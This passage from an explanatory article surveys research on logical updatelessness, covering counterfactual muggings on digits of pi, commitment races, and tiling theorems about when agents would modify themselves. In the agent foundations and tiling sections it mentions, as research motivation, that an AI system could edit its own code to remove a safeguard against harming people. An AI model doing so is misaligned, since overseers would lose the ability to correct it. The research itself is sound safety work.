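| How common primes of this size are | 0.43% | −$56 | Refuse |
| The number is also odd | 0.87% | −$12 | Refuse |
| It isn't divisible by 3 either | 1.3% | $32 | Pay |
| It has no prime factor below 100 | 3.6% | $265 | Pay |
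| A stronger test proves it composite | 0% | −$100 | Refuse |

The agent's choice changes three times as it learns more. The first row seems to assume too little knowledge, because anyone who knows what a prime is can find out that large ones are rare. The last row includes the calculation that a logically updateless agent is supposed to ignore. It is hard to say which of the rows in between should count as the agent's prior.

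The parity of a distant digit of pi, the standard example of a logical coin, is an unusually easy case because it doesn't have this problem. No quick test shifts the probability from one half, so the agent gets the same answer wherever it stops before calculating the digit.

One commenter proposed choosing the level of ignorance by asking how Omega picked the statement. Suppose Omega says it would have paid the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided that the agent would pay $1 otherwise. The commenter thought the agent should treat this as a game whose outcome depends on Omega's selection process, and ignore its own uncertainty about primes. Demski objected that an agent has no reason to adopt Omega's beliefs. It could give away $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world it had always considered incredibly unlikely, just because Omega considered that world likely.

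The commenter gave up the original claim but still held that if Omega searches for complicated false statements and asks for money on those, the agent should refuse, even if it can't tell that the statements are false. Demski granted that if a fair process was equally likely to produce a true statement, an agent might pay even on "P and not P", because the policy does well on average. How Omega picks its statements clearly matters, but this only solves the problem when the selection process gives the agent the odds. If Omega asks about a single conjecture for some unrelated reason, the agent still has to decide how much mathematics to use.

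### A hint about the coin

An agent can look at only some of the evidence before it commits, and the sceptic who denied in 2018 that impossible worlds exist gives an example in which this is better. The coin is a bit, and the stakes are the same as in the sceptic's other mugging. Omega asks for $1 if the bit is 0, and pays $2 if it is 1 and the agent would have paid on a 0. The agent can first look at a hint, a second bit that matches the coin 75% of the time.

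Always paying without looking averages 50 cents, as before. If the agent looks at the hint, a policy of paying is worth

- 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 when the hint is 1
- 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25 when the hint is 0.

The agent should therefore pay only when the hint is 1. This averages 0.5 × 1.25 = $0.625, so looking first gains 12.5 cents.

The calculation assumes that when the coin is 1 and Omega imagines a 0, Omega leaves the hint unchanged. Omega could instead imagine a hint that fits the imagined coin. The hint would then probably be 0, the imagined agent would refuse, and the real agent would lose its reward.

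| What Omega does with the hint when it imagines a 0 | Always pay | Pay only if the hint is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it as it was | $0.50 | $0.625 |
| Draws a new one, which is 0 with a 75% chance | $0.50 | $0.125 |
| Sets it to 0 | $0.50 | −$0.125 |

If the agent thinks that Omega will either keep the hint or set it to 0, it should choose its policy before looking unless it is more than five-sixths sure that Omega will keep the hint.

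The sceptic generalises the first row. Let x be any information that the predictor holds fixed, and let π be the agent's policy for everything else. Then

Σₓ P(x) × max over π of E[U | x, π] ≥ max over π of Σₓ P(x) × E[U | x, π]

The agent learns x before choosing its policy on the left side, and chooses a single policy without knowing x on the right side. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has learned x can still choose the policy it would have chosen without knowing x. This is the standard proof that free information is never harmful, applied to policies instead of actions. It suggests that the agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed, then commit to a policy before learning anything else.

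The rule works well in the version of the mugging where nobody edits anything. In that version, Omega forecasts the agent's choice when everyone has 10^5 steps of computation. If a hint about the digit takes fewer steps than that, Omega can take its value into account, so the agent may as well use it. If the hint takes 10^7 steps, Omega has to forecast the hint along with everything else that would accompany an odd digit. This is like drawing a new hint, so the agent should commit without using the hint.

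It is harder to apply to the large number. Suppose the agent pays only if it finds no prime factor below 100, which happens for about 12% of numbers. When the number is prime, Omega has to imagine a composite one, and the problem doesn't specify whether that number must also have no small factors. If it must, the agent's policy earns about $32 on average. If Omega instead imagines a typical composite number, which has a small factor about 88% of the time, the policy loses about $7.

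The agent also has to find out what the predictor holds fixed, and it may accidentally learn the coin's value in the process. The inequality assumes ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors. Even so, the rule seems right when the agent understands the predictor well. But its answer depends on the particular predictor, so an agent that will meet many unknown predictors needs another way to decide how much to compute.

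### A free parameter

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that there is no general answer. Soto and Demski had built a framework in which agents learn mathematics through logical inductors, hoping to combine the benefits of learning and updatelessness. Soto concluded that the framework only confirmed that the two conflict. It left the choice of what to update on as a "free parameter".

This parameter has far more settings than a single stopping time. If an agent could learn three facts, it can let its choices depend on each one or not, which gives 2³ = 8 possible commitments. With 100 facts there are about 10^30. These commitments don't form a single scale from less updateless to more, because an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second.

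An agent that could foresee every use of a fact wouldn't face a conflict. Soto imagines someone who knows that the parity of the trillionth digit of pi will be useful only if a quiz show host asks for it. They can commit to calculating it for the host and otherwise acting as if they didn't know it. A successor program that calculates the digit for a plain bet but pays in the mugging uses the same solution. Usually, though, an agent can't list in advance all the situations where a fact will help or harm it.

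Soto argues that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which facts to use, it faces the same problem in making that decision. If the decision depends on all the facts, the agent has already updated on them. In the mugging, for example, an agent that knows the digit is even will decide to use this knowledge. If the decision doesn't depend on the facts, the agent has made it from its early beliefs, however bad those were.

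Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the talk of agents being scared to learn was a caricature. The agent's problem is deciding whether to let an action depend on a fact, using a prior that may be wrong. Yudkowsky's description seems correct for an agent whose prior anticipates everything it might learn, but nobody has found such a prior for mathematics.

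Another commenter wanted to set the parameter by a simple rule that an agent updates on all its computations and none of its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to stop computing. It pays when the coin is physical but refuses when the coin is a digit of pi. The commenter accepted this loss because they expected logical muggings to be rare, and added that an agent that foresaw one could build another agent to handle it.

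Soto gave three replies. First, philosophers, notably W. V. Quine, have questioned whether truths of logic are sharply distinct from truths about the world. Second, other agents may not follow the rule, and could gain an advantage by committing before they think. Third, an agent that builds a successor to handle a logical mugging must do so before it has thought much, so it may build a bad one. The commenter answered the first point by noting that a designer can specify an agent's observation channel and count everything else as computation. This is a good answer for a machine with a known design. The rule's main drawback is that it leaves the problem unsolved for logical coins, including in cases like agent simulates predictor, where the agent itself would have collected the gain.

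Reflective consistency also doesn't determine how much an agent should compute before it commits. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched results on when several kinds of updateless agent would preserve their own properties over time. Their theorem that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself holds for any prior, so an agent that froze its beliefs after one second of thought would be as stable as one that froze them after a year.

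Soto's argument is convincing against a rule that would work from every possible starting point, but it doesn't exclude rules that work from the starting points agents actually have. Soto accepts that an agent might notice that learning certain kinds of fact is usually safe. In 2024, Diffractor was working on unpublished results in which updateless policies do well in the long run, assuming that not too many facts are harmful to learn.

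### A policy chooser that keeps learning

An agent that commits too early to a policy it can never change may be stuck with a bad one. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives an example. Omega tosses a coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100, which the agent pays. Omega then comes back every week, forever, with the same request about the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

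Each week is still worth $4,950 by the agent's prior, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would pay the first time will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have given away $10,000. He asks anyone who doesn't to imagine a digit of pi in place of the coin toss, and to consider whether the other value of the digit still seems as real after years of payments.

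Soto prefers to handle such cases with "slow-learning policy selection". A small agent, which does little computation, chooses policies for a big agent to follow far into the future. The small agent also learns, but much more slowly. If the small agent thinks paying is right, the big agent will go on paying long after calculating the digit. Eventually the small agent may learn enough to change the policy.

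Demski's algorithm already does this if f keeps growing. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that an inductor has determined the first 2^s digits of pi by stage s. Every week, Omega asks about the 10,000th decimal digit, which the early stage will have determined once f(n) reaches 14. If the agent treats week n as problem n, it behaves as follows.

| f(n), rounded down | First week in which the agent refuses | Total paid if the digit is even | Expected total at even odds |
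|---|---|---|---|
| n/2 | 28 | $2,700 | $133,650 |
| √n | 196 | $19,500 | $965,250 |
| log₂(n) | 16,384 | $1,638,300 | $81,095,850 |

With the logarithm, the agent keeps paying for about 314 years. At even odds, the slowest learner always has the highest expected total. But a learner this slow also uses very crude beliefs to choose its policies for every other problem during those centuries.

A slow learner isn't fully reflectively consistent. At the start, the small agent wants to bind the big agent to pay forever, because each extra week is worth $4,950 by its current beliefs. The design works only if it prevents the small agent from doing this. Soto accepts the instability and thinks any problem this method can't solve is unsolvable in principle, because nobody can have the full benefits of both updating and not updating. Soto also finds the slow learner a more realistic picture of people.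 They sometimes stick to a policy, such as retaliating against wrongdoers, when it no longer benefits them, but they do revise their policies over time.

A reader disagreed that an agent must trade off updating against not updating. The reader argued that an agent that knows what a predictor did only has to delay using this knowledge until it has chosen its policy, so that the predictor can follow the first part of its reasoning. This describes the agent simulates predictor problem well, because the agent can work out that taking one box pays better even if it reasons only briefly before choosing its policy. It is less helpful for the prime number problem, where a short delay and a long one lead to different policies and the agent has no obvious way to choose between them.

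### Why two agents may each hurry to commit

Committing early helps most against an opponent who will adapt. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, the driver who swerves gets 0, and each loses 100 if they crash. A driver who knows that the other has committed to going straight does best to swerve.

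Each driver therefore wants to commit first. Waiting to see what the other does is risky, and so is reasoning about it, because a driver may work out that the opponent has already committed and then have to swerve. Committing before this reasoning lets the driver avoid being the one who adapts.

Suppose each driver starts out 95% confident that the other will give way. Committing to go straight then seems to be worth

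0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

which is better than the 0 that a driver gets by giving way. Both commit, and both lose 100. Each made the best choice by their own prior, but the priors were wrong, and neither driver did the thinking that might have corrected them. *The Commitment Races problem* describes this as a general danger for agents that choose by consequences, and raises the possibility that people could create such a situation by building AI systems that modify themselves.

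Demski doubted that two updateless agents would coordinate well, partly because each has to choose a whole policy, which is a more complicated decision, and has less time to make it. The agents also can't rely on going back to a shared state of ignorance, because they have no reason to expect that their remaining beliefs will match once they set aside what they know.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a way to limit the damage from a hasty commitment. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, as opposed to one it had considered unlikely, it revises its prior to include that possibility and asks which policy would have been best under the revised prior. An agent that had committed to paying Omega without imagining No-mega, the rival who rewards refusers, could reconsider the commitment on hearing of No-mega.

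This wouldn't release an agent from paying on a digit of pi. The agent had considered both parities when it committed, so calculating the digit doesn't make it aware of a new possibility. The two drivers aren't released either if they had considered the chance that the other would commit but judged it too low. But a comment on the original proposal describes a second ground for revising a prior, which is reflection on how one should set priors. A driver who concluded that 95% had never been a reasonable prior could withdraw the commitment, if there was still time to swerve.

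## Why does agent foundations research count this as unsolved?

Agent foundations is the part of AI safety research that studies, mostly through mathematics and thought experiments, how an agent should reason, learn and choose when it is itself part of the world. One concern is self-modification. If an AI system can edit its own code, or persuade someone else to edit it, a safeguard against harming people lasts only while the system has no reason to remove it. Demski and colleagues therefore ask which properties an agent would choose to keep. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

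The same question arises between different agents. Engineers want to know when they can trust an AI system's decisions, and they want the system to let them change it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also argues that tiling is worth studying because it is a strict requirement that rules out many otherwise promising decision theories. Updateless decision theory meets the requirement when the agent learns only by observing. Nobody has found a version that meets it and makes good use of what the agent later computes.

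### Handing control to a stronger reasoner

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant argues that logical updatelessness is hard because the agent has to hand control to something it doesn't understand.

1. A reflectively stable agent never has a conflict between what its earlier and later selves want. Garrabrant thinks this requires a single centre of control that stays the same over time.
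2. In the models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent is logically omniscient and learns only by observing. It is as powerful at the start as it will ever be.
3. It can therefore choose a complete policy at the start. Its later selves only have to look up what to do.
4. An agent that also learns by computing becomes smarter over time. Its first self is too weak to plan a response to every mathematical result that a later self might reach.
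5. The first self therefore has to choose a complicated program, which will do reasoning that the first self can't follow.
6. The centre of control has to be simple enough for the first self to follow, and the much more powerful later self has to keep working on its behalf.

A policy for one coin toss is a table with two rows, and a policy for ten tosses has 1,024 rows. An agent could in principle check every row before committing to the policy. It can't do this for a program that will spend a year doing new mathematics and then act on the results. Slepnev's successor program avoided this problem because its designer already knew about the mugging and had only one bit to set.

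Garrabrant calls the general problem robust delegation, which means getting a more powerful agent to do what a limited agent wants. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI system. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other, but it may find it hard to stay that way.

This account explains why choosing a program early is much riskier than choosing a table of responses, but it leaves open what the first self should believe about mathematics. Even an agent that could trust its successor completely would need to assign some probability to the digit being odd before it told the successor to pay.

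Demski and Garrabrant later placed logical updatelessness in a wider set of problems. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold every possible version of the game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, can reason about herself, and is made of parts that she or others can alter. She faces four groups of problems: how to choose, how to model a world larger than herself, how to delegate to a smarter successor, and how to keep her own parts from working against each other.

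"Embedded Agency" lists logical updatelessness under decision theory, its first group of problems, because it requires combining Dai's theory, which is very Bayesian, with logical uncertainty, which is much less so. But it also belongs with the other groups. Dai's theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, and Emmy, the paper's example of an embedded agent, sometimes has to think of possibilities that her earlier self had never considered. Delegation is also difficult for agents that rely on proofs, because Löb's theorem prevents them from consistently trusting a reasoner more powerful than themselves.

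### When an agent has no wish to change itself

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues start from this and prove results about agents that maximise expected utility. The simplest result is that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

For each policy π, they define an effective policy, eff(π), that looks the same from outside but involves no self-modification. Suppose that π has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will later pay Omega. Under eff(π), the robot only pretends to use the iron, and then pays Omega anyway. Their first assumption, Policy Fairness, puts the earlier idea of a fair environment in these terms:

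if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | the agent follows π₁] = E[u | the agent follows π₂]

**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as in Dai's 2010 rule, doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Therefore, by Policy Fairness, π and eff(π) have the same expected utility, so a self-modifying policy is never strictly better.

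The theorem also covers a logically omniscient agent, which refuses to pay in the logical mugging, so tiling alone doesn't produce logical updatelessness.

An agent that settles every choice in advance also never has to trust its future decisions. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed the Vingean principle, which says that a result about self-trust should cover agents that can't predict what their successors will do. For example, a chess player who hires a stronger player can't predict the stronger player's moves, or there would be no need to hire anyone, and so has to trust the stronger player for more general reasons.

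Dai's original 2009 rule fits this principle better because it chooses one action at a time. But it can get stuck, as in the example with the red and green buttons. The next theorem excludes such cases with a second assumption, Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π*, then each action π recommends also looks at least as good as the action in π* when the agent considers that action alone.

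**Theorem 2.** Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, an agent that follows Dai's original rule doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

Suppose the agent did strictly prefer a self-modification. Its actual policy π* would then include that action. By Policy Fairness, eff(π*) is as good as π* overall. By Policy Coordination, the action eff(π*) recommends in the same situation must look at least as good as the self-modification. But that action isn't a self-modification, which contradicts the assumption.

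Demski and colleagues consider this only a modest improvement, because they have more or less assumed that the agent thinks well of its own decisions. A third theorem comes closer to the Vingean principle. In it, the agent knows only that its later action will maximise expected utility, not which action that will be. But it requires that each self-modification change only one later response, and that the agent not underestimate the value of its later choice. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the principle.

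In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (January 2026), Demski described a follow-up called *Communication & Trust* as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat self-modifying actions as a separate class that is certain to work. The follow-up gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

### When thinking changes the agent's beliefs

The theorems assume a fixed prior, and a logical inductor's early prices make a bad prior. Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to use later information whenever this does no harm, so that a bad prior matters less. Their example is a counterfactual mugging on a coin of unknown bias. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Omega then tosses the coin, asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

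Suppose that the agent sees ten practice tosses, all heads. The chance of another head is then 11/12. If Omega's prediction concerns what the agent would do after those same ten tosses, a policy of paying is worth

100 × 1/12 − 10 × 11/12 ≈ −$0.83

and the agent should refuse. But Omega might instead consider every set of practice tosses the agent could have seen, and pay the $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would pay. Whatever the agent decides to do after ten heads then affects its reward after every other set of tosses too. Relative to the probability of seeing ten heads, deciding to pay after them adds $50 and costs about $9.17, so the agent should pay.

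The agent should therefore take the practice tosses into account exactly when Omega does. Ordinary probability theory gives this answer without any special rule. Let φ be the statement that the agent makes a certain choice in one situation, and let o range over everything it might observe. Then

E[u | φ] = Σₒ p(o | φ) × E[u | φ, o]

If φ makes no difference to the probabilities of the observations or to the expected utility after any other observation, only one term in the sum depends on the choice, so the agent can choose as if it had updated. Demski and colleagues would like the same to hold for facts the agent computes, but it isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent thinks.

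They suggest treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible list of prices. But a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence that states all of today's prices is far longer than any sentence priced today. The agent therefore has no useful probabilities for the observations its policy has to cover.

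Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that assigns these missing probabilities. On day n − 1, its price for a sentence φ must satisfy

Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ_Q Pₙ₋₁(tomorrow's price list is Q) × Q[φ]

where Q[φ] is the price of φ on the list Q. Today's price is then the average of tomorrow's possible prices, and moving from one day to the next becomes an ordinary Bayesian update. This would remove one of the obstacles to using a logical inductor as a prior.

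Suppose "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today. The inductor might give a 50% chance to lists on which the price is $1 and a 50% chance to lists on which it is zero. These prices average 50 cents, so the equation holds, and the agent can plan for both results. But the inductor could also be certain that the price will still be 50 cents tomorrow. The equation holds in this case too, even though the agent has given no chance to learning the digit. Demski and colleagues call this solution unsatisfying and take it as a sign that the proposal needs further constraints.

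An updateless agent also needs to know what would follow from its choices under each price list. In the mugging, it has to connect paying under prices that indicate an even digit with receiving $10,000 under prices that indicate an odd one. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two more conditions would help. The first is that the agent's expectation for A + B equals the sum of its expectations for A and B. The second, proposed by Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement must believe its instances to the same extent, even instances too long to have a market price. Demski and colleagues have not proved a tiling theorem for such an agent.

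*Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces some of the assumptions behind the third theorem with results about learning. The agent faces many rounds and may misjudge how good its later choices will be. Let ρₜ be the amount by which its best self-modification seems to beat its best alternative in round t, or zero if it doesn't. Under certain conditions,

(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T) / T → 0

as the number of rounds T grows. This is a real advance over assuming that the agent already knows the value of its later choices. However, the average can fall to zero even if the agent wants to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, and a single permanent modification may be enough to remove a safeguard.

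The result also doesn't provide a logical prior. It uses the prices from a single round to compare modifying the agent with leaving it alone. An agent that computed the digit between two rounds could assign the policy of paying a value of $4,950 in the first round and −$100 in the second. The theorem doesn't compare these two valuations, but a logically updateless agent has to avoid the disagreement between them.

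### Learning to behave as if updateless

Demski suggested in 2019 that researchers might stop trying to build an agent with a fixed prior and instead look for a learning process that reaches the same answers. He still thought agents should be updateless about observations, but updatelessness about computation no longer seemed to make sense to him. He was uncomfortable treating the two differently because he doubted they could be cleanly separated.

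Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, handles the original mugging. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that it replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. An agent might believe only that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case its beliefs allow.

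Kosoy's version of the mugging uses a fair coin, a request for $100 and a prize of $1 million. The agent plays repeatedly and learns a model in which Omega may predict anything, but the agent receives infinite utility if a prediction ever turns out wrong. This model is consistent with everything the agent sees, because Omega is never wrong.

| Omega's prediction | Agent's policy is to pay | Agent's policy is to refuse |
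|---|---|---|
| The agent will pay | $499,950 | Infinite |
| The agent will refuse | Infinite | $0 |
| Worst case | $499,950 | $0 |

A wrong prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right, and it pays. To keep to this plan after the coin has landed, the agent needs an unusual update rule that keeps track of the utility it expected in the branch that didn't happen and how likely the current branch was beforehand. When Omega asks for the $100, the agent therefore still compares an expected $499,950 from a policy of paying with nothing from a policy of refusing.

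The method works only if what happens to the agent doesn't depend on its choices in situations of probability zero. Kosoy calls this condition pseudo-causality. If Omega's request has no chance of occurring, Omega's prediction is never tested, so a wrong prediction no longer brings infinite utility. In the worst case, Omega expected a refusal and the agent gets nothing, whatever its policy.

A digit that the agent can calculate seems to fail this condition. Omega's request has probability zero if the digit is odd, and the prize has probability zero if it is even, so paying on an even digit only loses $100. Kosoy's reasoning could apply to a long series of muggings on digits too far into pi to predict, since a learner would have to treat them like coin tosses, but that is an easier problem than a single mugging.

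### Updating on everything

Another response is to give up updatelessness. According to Soto, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann thinks that agents should be completely updateful and that theorists should stop talking about counterfactuals. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski gives his understanding of Herrmann's view, based on their conversations. On this account, updateless theories are for choosing the best policy and evidential decision theory is for choosing the best action, so the two don't conflict. One can then advise a programmer to write an agent that pays, and advise an agent that already knows the digit to refuse.

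*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach. It describes an agent that models itself and predicts the results of each action by conditioning on it, while remaining uncertain about which universe it is in and which policy it is running. The agent treats its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can take that similarity into account without using logical counterfactuals, which don't yet have a precise mathematical definition. But it judges actions by its current predictions, so it should refuse to pay once it knows the digit is even.

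An agent that updates on everything can still be consistent in one common sense. A commenter on Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* raised what philosophers call sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will do later and makes only plans it will carry out. In the mugging, such an agent foresees that it will refuse, so it never plans to pay. Dai replied that before the toss, the agent would still rewrite itself, if it could, into one that pays. The commenter then asked whether needing to make commitments is a fault.

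An agent that wants to rewrite itself is hard to call irrational without already assuming that a good agent shouldn't need commitments, but it is a practical problem for a designer concerned about safeguards. Wyeth, who also favours updating, grants that evidential decision theory doesn't tile and that agents that follow it might modify themselves in increasingly arcane ways. He suspects people could still understand the results. He is also open to an updateless solution, perhaps with a prior under which nearly every commitment looks bad until the agent has become smart.

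How much an updateful agent loses depends on how often situations like the logical mugging arise. Soto expects equivalent situations in bargaining. The commenter who wanted agents to update only on their computations asked for an example in which ignoring a computed fact helps, since it seemed to do harm in races to commit. The number game between a human and a powerful agent may be such an example, since the agent loses money by adapting to what it predicts.

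### Keeping all or part of the ideal

Garrabrant described updatelessness as basically the only known way to make a reflectively stable agent. Demski defends it as an ideal in *Coherent Care*. He thinks a decision problem should specify how different agents would fare if placed in it, as well as an agent's present beliefs and available actions. He opposes the view that those beliefs and actions alone make up the problem.

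His example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Omega fills the large box for any agent that would leave the small one behind even on seeing the large one empty. Once an agent sees that the large box is empty, taking the small one is obviously better from that point on. But an agent that would leave the small box behind never sees the large one empty, and it earns more. Judged by their average results, agents should leave the small box behind, and they should pay in the original mugging.

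Demski requires an agent's beliefs to match what really happens, because it would be unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame it for its choice. A weaker form of this condition lets Omega ask what an agent would do if it saw something that never occurs, which favours updateless theories. A stronger form requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever anyone runs its decision procedure, even in Omega's imagination, so an imagined agent would have to allow for the chance that it is imaginary. Under the stronger form, Omega couldn't consult a simulated agent that is certain of a false digit, and some logical muggings would no longer be legitimate problems.

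Even if we accept the weaker form, the updateless agent needs a prior that the problem doesn't supply, while causal and evidential decision theorists need only their current beliefs. Demski considers this a real disadvantage. He thinks one of the main open questions for supporters of updatelessness is which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

Researchers could also keep updatelessness only for commitments that benefit some possible worlds without sacrificing others. *Coherent Care* sketches a version of this between the two extremes. Demski divides the possible worlds into groups that the agent might care about separately, and rules out a policy if another does at least as well in every group and better in at least one.

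Suppose the agent cares separately about the worlds where a coin lands heads and those where it lands tails. In the mugging, paying yields $10,000 in one group and −$100 in the other, while refusing yields nothing in either. Neither policy beats the other in both groups, so the agent is allowed to refuse. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, always paying yields $9,900 in both groups, which rules out always refusing. If all the worlds form a single group, only the average counts, and the agent has to pay in the mugging too. Demski hasn't worked out the details. To apply the idea to a digit of pi, the agent would still need a group of worlds where the digit has the wrong parity.

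Others doubt that logical updatelessness is a separate problem. In the comments under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, one participant argued that any program that computes a digit's parity must have some part that corresponds to the parity, even if nobody has a principled way to find it. The participant thought this difficulty shows that logical counterfactuals matter, but not that updatelessness raises a deeper question of its own. With a method for finding that part, Omega would know what to edit, but an agent that has computed the digit would still need a reason to give the other parity any weight.

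Dai has become less confident in the theory he started. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that he isn't sure the theory is even on the right track. He thinks its main contribution may be that it replaced one large open problem in decision theory with many.

Demski's research plans for 2026 focus on trust between agents that do update, not on logical updatelessness. *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project with two logical inductors. One represents human progress in science and philosophy, the other represents the progress of AI, and the aim is to find out when one should trust the other. The project still involves relying on a reasoner one can't fully predict, but it doesn't require either inductor to act on beliefs it has already revised.
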